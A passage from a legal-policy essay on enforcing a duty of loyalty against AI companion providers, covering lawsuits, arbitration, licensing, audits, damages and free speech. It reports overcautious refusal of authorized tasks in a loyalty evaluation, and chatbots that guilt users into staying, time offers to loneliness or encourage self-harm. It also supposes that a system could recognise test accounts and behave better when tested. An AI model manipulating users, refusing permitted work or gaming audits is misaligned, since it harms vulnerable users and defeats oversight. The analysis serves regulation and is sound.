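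The FTC could bring a case against a provider, but it has no duty of loyalty to enforce. It would have to show that the provider's conduct was unfair or deceptive, and the unfairness test is poorly suited to emotional harm. In 2021, the Supreme Court also held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the commission could not use its power to seek injunctions to recover money, which had been its quickest way to reach a company's profits. It can still get refunds by a slower route, and penalties from companies that break one of its rules or orders. A statute like the Data Care Act could fill this gap by penalizing disloyalty itself.

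### State attorneys general

States have been more aggressive. Kentucky was the first to sue Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026), and relied on existing data privacy and deceptive practices laws. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) reports that the January 2026 complaint has five counts and seeks $2,000 for each willful violation. No court appears to have ruled on the allegations.

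Kentucky filed its complaint against Character.AI with many passages blacked out, then released the full text in October. As Horwitz (2026) reports in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, the state accuses the company of a design that "prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing", which in effect alleges a conflict of interest. But the newly visible examples are mostly conversations in which chatbots encouraged users to hurt themselves, and it isn't clear how those conversations came about, so they are better evidence of danger than of the company's motive. A user's email to the company's help center in March 2025, reporting that a chatbot had turned abusive, could matter more because it suggests that the company knew about the danger.

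Florida's case against OpenAI and Sam Altman comes closer to regulating engagement. The state sued in June 2026 and asked for a temporary injunction in September. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), Florida wants the court to stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged, which a duty of loyalty might also require. Florida also objects to the chatbot's use of first-person language. Other requests go much further, such as keeping minors off ChatGPT. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes a demand that OpenAI stop developing models without guardrails from third parties. A judge could grant the request about prolonged conversations and refuse the rest, but Florida would still have to base that request on existing law. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the suit to give other plaintiffs a playbook and legislators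 a list of features to ban, whether or not Florida wins.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. According to the summary in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to build users' trust and then abused that trust. Balkin's con artist also builds trust in order to abuse it, so these suits will test how much of his standard ordinary consumer law already covers. OpenAI points to its safeguards and says that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). That average reveals little about the few who talk to it for hours, from whom a disloyal provider would profit most.

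Attorneys general can usually demand documents before they sue, and they can combine small losses that no single user would sue over. They can also get companies to change their products. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that in August Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. But attorneys general choose their cases, and so far they have mostly chosen cases about children. Ruth is 34, so an attorney general with a small staff may never pursue her $70.

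According to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), 40 attorneys general have asked for protections in any sale of the bankrupt company. They worry that a buyer could reverse the restrictions Character.AI had voluntarily placed on what minors could do on the app. Bankruptcy generally halts private lawsuits against a company, but a state may continue a case that enforces its consumer laws. The state can't collect money from the company outside the bankruptcy, so Kentucky might win a judgment and then have to wait with the other creditors to be paid.

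### Private suits and arbitration

Users and their families have brought dozens of suits against OpenAI alone, mostly over deaths and serious injuries. A claim as small as Ruth's would need a class action, or a statute that let her recover more than she lost.

Her terms of service may prevent both a class action and a trial. Many consumer contracts require arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the court, and forbid users from combining their claims. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state rules that would make these bans unenforceable. Arbitration also makes disloyalty harder to prove, because the parties usually exchange fewer documents and the public rarely sees the result.

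The Virginia General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Chatbots and Minors Act* (2026), Senator Durant's bill, would have voided any contract term that stops a person from enforcing a claim in court. That provision would probably fail against an arbitration clause for the same reason. North Carolina's S963 bars users from waiving their rights and remedies but doesn't mention arbitration, and a provider would argue that Ruth has waived nothing if an arbitrator can award her the same $1,000. Congress could solve this by exempting loyalty claims from the Federal Arbitration Act, as it did in 2022 for disputes over sexual assault and harassment.

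Children have a better chance of escaping arbitration clauses because they can disaffirm, or cancel, their contracts, but a family may first have to fight over that right. In September 2025 a mother told a Senate subcommittee that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration based on terms her son accepted at 15. She said those terms capped the company's liability at $100. The company denied ever claiming that limit in her case.

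An attorney general isn't bound by the provider's terms of service, having never agreed to them. A state suit is therefore more reliable when a small loss is spread over many adults. Private suits are still useful when officials lose interest. Thousands of users can also file for arbitration at once, which may cost a provider more in fees than the claims are worth.

### Licensing

A client can report a disloyal lawyer to the body that licensed her, which can discipline her even if the client never sues. The North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (S963, 2026) would create something similar for chatbots that deal substantially with health information. A licensed company would have to undergo an outside audit every year, send the state quarterly performance reports, and carry liability insurance. Inspectors could test how the chatbot responds in various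 scenarios and demand all records of its development and testing.

State inspectors would have more regular access than any other enforcer, so they could ask, before any user had noticed, why a new version of a companion pleads with users. But the license would probably not cover an app used only for romance or adventure stories. The bill also provides $50,000 for publicizing the licensing rules but no money for inspectors who understand machine learning.

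The bill makes it unlawful to offer a health chatbot without a license, but its $50,000 penalty applies only to breaches of the sections on identifying the chatbot and on inspections. A company that never applied for a license might therefore avoid the penalty that a licensed company would pay for an inadequate notice identifying its chatbot.

### Federal preemption

Federal law can displace state law, and AI companies have asked Congress to replace the states' varied rules with one national rule. As of early December 2026, no federal statute appears to displace state chatbot laws in general. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, but one that President Trump signed in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the FTC to explain when such laws conflict with the federal ban on deception.

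The FTC proposed its explanation in July 2026. Companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The proposal is mainly about politics, as the title of PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) suggests. A provider might still cite it against a duty of loyalty, since the duty would change what a companion says. The argument would be weak, because a companion that stops telling Ruth "I exist solely for you" deceives her less than before, and a policy statement does not bind the courts.

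The executive order called for a federal law that would override many state AI laws but leave those on child safety in place. If Congress passed such a law, New York's list of banned features for minors would probably survive, but a state duty of loyalty to adults like Ruth might not.

### What would prove disloyalty

An attorney general investigating Ruth's provider would start with how the company defines its metrics, because the definitions show what it counts as success. If the team behind the Sunday-night offer measured purchases and renewals but never asked users how they felt afterwards, the investigator would know that the team was tracking the company's interests and not the users'. That wouldn't settle the case, because every business tracks its sales.

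The reward specification, the formula that scores replies in training, is more direct evidence. If it gives a reply extra credit when Ruth returns the next day, it trains the companion to serve the provider's interest. But the conflict may not be visible in the formula when the scores depend on human judgments. OpenAI's April 2025 update rewarded thumbs-up ratings, and Meta told its annotators to pick the more engaging reply. The investigator would therefore also need the human raters' instructions and a sample of their choices.

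Experiment records would probably be the best evidence. An A/B test shows that a company had two versions, knew what each did and chose one. If a version that pleaded with users increased renewals but made people feel worse, and the company released it anyway, the record would show both the conflict of interest and how the company resolved it. If the test measured only renewals, the record would at least show what the company based its decision on. The names of the people who approved the release also matter, because those people can testify.

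A design memo can show why a provider made a design choice. A provider would find it hard to explain away a memo with the line "Users convert best when they say they're lonely." The absence of such a memo proves little, since employees learn not to write these things down, and a company may claim that messages to its lawyers are privileged.

Chat logs would show what happened to Ruth and how often it happened to others. An investigator could match them with the time of each offer to establish that the offer followed the "lonely" label. The logs also contain the confidences the duty is meant to protect, so the investigator should begin with a small sample with names removed. S963 would make even this difficult, because its 30-day deletion rule could destroy the conversations long before the end of the two years a user has to sue after discovering a violation.

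The evidence a court needs depends on how the duty is worded. Under the strict rule for trustees, the conflict itself is the breach, so evidence of a reward for retention might be enough. Virginia's February 11 substitute would have required proof that a feature was designed to put revenue or engagement ahead of well-being, so memos and approvals would be important. S963 requires a significant conflict with users' best interests, so evidence of the effect on users would help most.

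Private plaintiffs can usually demand these records only after a judge has let their case proceed, and they may not know enough to get that far. Legislators could require providers to keep metric definitions, reward specifications and experiment results for several years. If a provider couldn't produce them, a court could presume that the conflict had influenced the design unless the provider proved otherwise. Langbein would put the same burden on trustees, because they know why they acted. The cost would be modest, because a company that tests versions every week already creates most of these records.

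### What audits can and can't show

An auditor can also test a chatbot from outside. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) presents an open-source test for AI agents that act on a person's behalf, commissioned by a Stanford research initiative. The test has 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses. In one, a user wants a television for under $800, and the agent earns a 3% commission on some brands. To pass, the agent must either disclose the commission and keep it from influencing the recommendation, or leave those brands out and explain why.

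Greenwood ran the test on GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, after giving it written instructions to behave as a fiduciary. Another AI model, acting as judge, passed 33 of the 40 consumer answers and all seven business answers. The check for conflicts of interest applied to only three of the 47 scenarios, and GPT-4o mini passed it in all three. In most of the failures, GPT-4o mini was too cautious and refused purchases or other tasks that the user had authorized.

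That failure is relevant to companions because a provider worried about a loyalty audit might train its companion to change the subject whenever Ruth mentioned being lonely, which would look safe but help nobody. Otherwise, the results have little bearing on companion apps, because none of the scenarios is about companionship and dependence develops over months of conversation, not in reply to one request. Greenwood presents the results as a baseline for the method, not as proof that any product is loyal.

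More broadly, Greenwood proposes that companies promise specific, observable kinds of loyalty in their contracts. In April 2026 he reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found that none accepted such duties. A companion provider could be the first to accept one, for example by promising never to time offers according to a user's mood. If the provider broke that promise, Ruth could sue for breach of contract without proving that the provider was a fiduciary, and an auditor would know what to test.

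Testing that promise would be fairly easy. The auditor could open 1,000 accounts and use them identically, except for mentioning in half of them that the user had seen nobody since Friday and in the other half that the user had had a busy weekend. If 60% of the first group and 15% of the second received an offer within ten minutes, the app would clearly be making more offers to users because they seemed lonely.

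The auditor still wouldn't know why the system targeted lonely users. An employee might have written a rule to do it, or a model trained to increase sales might have learned to do it without anyone noticing. Writing the rule is disloyal, but the second case looks more like carelessness until the company finds out. Greenwood's scorers deliberately avoid this question by judging only a model's visible behavior, without inferring its internal state.

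Ruth's rival app, which pleads with everyone, would pass this test even if its employees had chosen the plea because it worked best on lonely people. A provider might also recognize test accounts by their lack of history and treat them more gently. Output tests are therefore best for enforcing rules about specific behaviors. For a general duty of loyalty, a failed test is a good reason to demand the company's experiment records.

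### What $1,000 per violation would add up to

S963 would let a user who sues recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees. The total depends heavily on what counts as a "violation", a term the bill doesn't define.

Suppose a companion app has 200,000 users in North Carolina. On 30 evenings in a year, it answers each user's goodbye with the guilt message. The company's A/B test shows that the message raises the share of users who buy the $70 annual plan from 10% to 15%, which means 10,000 extra sales. Serving each extra subscriber costs $20. All figures except the $1,000 are invented.

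| Basis | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds for the extra sales | 10,000 × $70 | $700,000 |
| Disgorgement of the extra profit | 10,000 × ($70 − $20) | $500,000 |
| $1,000 for each user | 200,000 × $1,000 | $200 million |
| $1,000 for each plea | 200,000 × 30 × $1,000 | $6 billion |

The bill forbids a company to design its chatbot disloyally. Counting each user once is the better reading of that duty, since the company designed the chatbot once and each user experienced the result. But the bill also forbids disloyal data processing, and a plaintiff could argue that the app processed data again for every plea.

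Illinois has already had this dispute over its law on fingerprints and other biometric data, which allows $1,000 for each negligent violation. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the state's highest court held that every scan is a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe its workers more than $17 billion. The legislature amended the law the next year so that each person could recover only once. North Carolina could avoid the dispute by writing "per user" into its bill.

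Courts may also refuse to award the full sum. After a jury found that the marketing company ViSalus had made about 1.85 million illegal robocalls, damages fixed at $500 per call came to $925 million. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that a total this large could violate due process and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether it did.

The $200 million might also shrink because S963 gives a private claim only to someone who "suffers injury in fact". A user who ignored the pleas and went to bed may have no injury, so a class could be much smaller than 200,000. This brings back the problem of proving harm, which a duty of loyalty was supposed to avoid. The bill does not impose the same condition on the attorney general, who could sue over the practice even if most users had lost nothing.

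Actual damages can be hard for an individual user to prove. In the example, 30,000 people bought the plan, and 20,000 of them would have bought it without the pleas. The experiment proves that the pleas caused the other 10,000 sales but can't identify those buyers, so Ruth might be unable to prove that she was one of them. Disgorgement doesn't require that proof, because a court needs only the company's total gain, which it can calculate from the same experiment.

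But disgorgement alone deters too little if most disloyalty stays hidden. If the company has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, it can expect to give up $50,000 for every $500,000 it makes. To remove the incentive, the sum has to satisfy:

payment per user = profit per user ÷ chance of being caught

The profit here is $2.50 per user, so the payment should be at least $25 per user, or $5 million in total. A payment of $1,000 per user would deter the company even if its chance of being caught were one in 400, but it would also put nearly any companion app out of business, because the average one earns so little. A sensible statute might require disgorgement in every case and add a smaller fixed sum per user, increased for knowing breaches.

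Neither S963 nor Virginia's introduced bill mentions disgorgement. S963 lets a court order any other relief it finds appropriate, which could include disgorgement, but a provider would contest that reading, so the drafters should name the remedy. Virginia's bill relies on actual damages, punitive damages for the worst conduct, and state penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. It doesn't define "violation", so if each user counted as one, the maximum penalty for 200,000 users could reach $10 billion.

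Large awards can also be impossible to collect. For example, a $200 million judgment against Character.AI would mostly have gone unpaid in its bankruptcy. The company said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if no bid allowed it to continue. An injunction requiring changes to the platform would have no effect once it had shut down.

If a provider stays in business, an injunction may help users most, because it stops the disloyal practice. The injunction has to be specific, since an order to "be loyal" would not tell the company what to do. A court could instead require the AI to let users leave the first time they say goodbye, except in an emergency, and an auditor could check whether it does. The court could also forbid the company to use subscription renewals to choose between versions of a model, and appoint a monitor to review its experiments.

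The FTC has sometimes gone further and made companies delete models trained on improperly obtained data, as it did with the photo app Everalbum in 2021. Deletion takes away a lasting benefit that a cash payment might leave with the company. With a companion, it would also take away the character. If Frank's provider had trained his companion disloyally, deleting the model would punish the provider but leave Frank grieving. Retraining it gradually, with notice, would usually be kinder.

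### Whether the duty would survive the First Amendment

A provider facing a loyalty claim is likely to argue that its chatbot's replies are protected speech, as Character.AI did in Garcia's case. In May 2025, Judge Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had compared it to video games and other media without explaining why words strung together by a language model are expressive. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the First Amendment might treat a choice differently if a company has left it to AI.

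Legislators shouldn't rely heavily on that ruling, because it came from one trial judge on an early motion and the case settled before she could return to the question. A provider could make a better argument by pointing to the people who write a character's personality and choose how it talks. Even if a chatbot has no rights of its own, a rule about what it may say can affect what its provider wants to express and what its users want to read.

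The Supreme Court made rules about what a chatbot says legally riskier in *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided in March 2026. Kaley Chiles, a licensed Colorado counselor who only talks with her clients, challenged the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors, which aims to change a patient's sexual orientation or gender identity. Colorado argued that it was regulating medical treatment. The court held, by eight votes to one, that the law regulated speech based on its viewpoint when applied to her talk therapy. It sent the case back to the lower courts because they had used too lenient a test.

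If a license doesn't turn a counselor's words into unprotected conduct, calling a provider a fiduciary probably won't turn a chatbot's words into unprotected conduct either. This weakens Balkin's argument that the relationship itself justifies regulation, at least for rules about conversation. The problem matters most for a therapist character, whose service is entirely talk.

Colorado's law allowed counselors to support one view of a client's identity but forbade them to promote another, whereas a general ban on manipulating users for profit takes no side on any subject. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote that a law regulating the content of therapy without favoring a viewpoint would raise a harder question. Some loyalty rules would be less neutral, however. If a companion may encourage Ruth to call her friends but may not tell her that they aren't worth calling,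 a provider could argue that the state has chosen a viewpoint.

Pleas that help sell something are easier to regulate because courts give commercial speech less protection than other speech, and give misleading commercial speech none. The $70 offer is plainly commercial, and so is a companion's plea when Ruth tries to cancel her subscription. The guilt message at bedtime is harder to classify because the companion is asking her to stay rather than buy something.

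Rulings on addictive social media feeds suggest how courts might treat rules about design. A California law restricts feeds that select posts for minors based on their past behavior, unless a parent consents. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), a federal appeals court refused to block that restriction as a whole. It reasoned that some algorithms may express a platform's own message while others may only respond to what users do, so courts would have to examine them individually. But it did block a rule requiring platforms to hide like counts from minors by default, because that rule depended on the content platforms displayed. Individual platforms have since challenged the law.

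A rule against training a companion to maximize return visits would probably have a better chance of surviving a free-speech challenge than a list of forbidden sentences. The training rule applies whatever the companion talks about, and rewarding any reply that brings a user back expresses no particular message. A provider would argue that it uses training to give a character a personality, much as an author revises a draft. That argument is stronger against a rule that a companion must not be trained to sound sad, because that rule targets what the companion says even though it regulates training.

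Rules about data are probably safer still. A ban on selling Ruth's confession, or on using it to time an offer, leaves the companion free to say anything to her. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that could have shut the app down. It relied on the government's interest in protecting Americans' data and applied a less demanding test than it uses for laws aimed at a message. But in 2011 the court struck down Vermont's law on prescription records, which let many people use the records but kept them from drug companies that wanted them for marketing. A confidentiality rule should therefore cover everyone who might exploit a user's confidences, not only an unpopular kind of buyer.

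The same distinction applies to remedies. A court could order Ruth's provider to stop using subscription renewals as a reward when training the companion, and to keep her confessions from its sales team, without dictating the companion's replies. If the companion still begged her to stay, the court could ask to see the provider's next round of experiments before considering a ban on such pleas.
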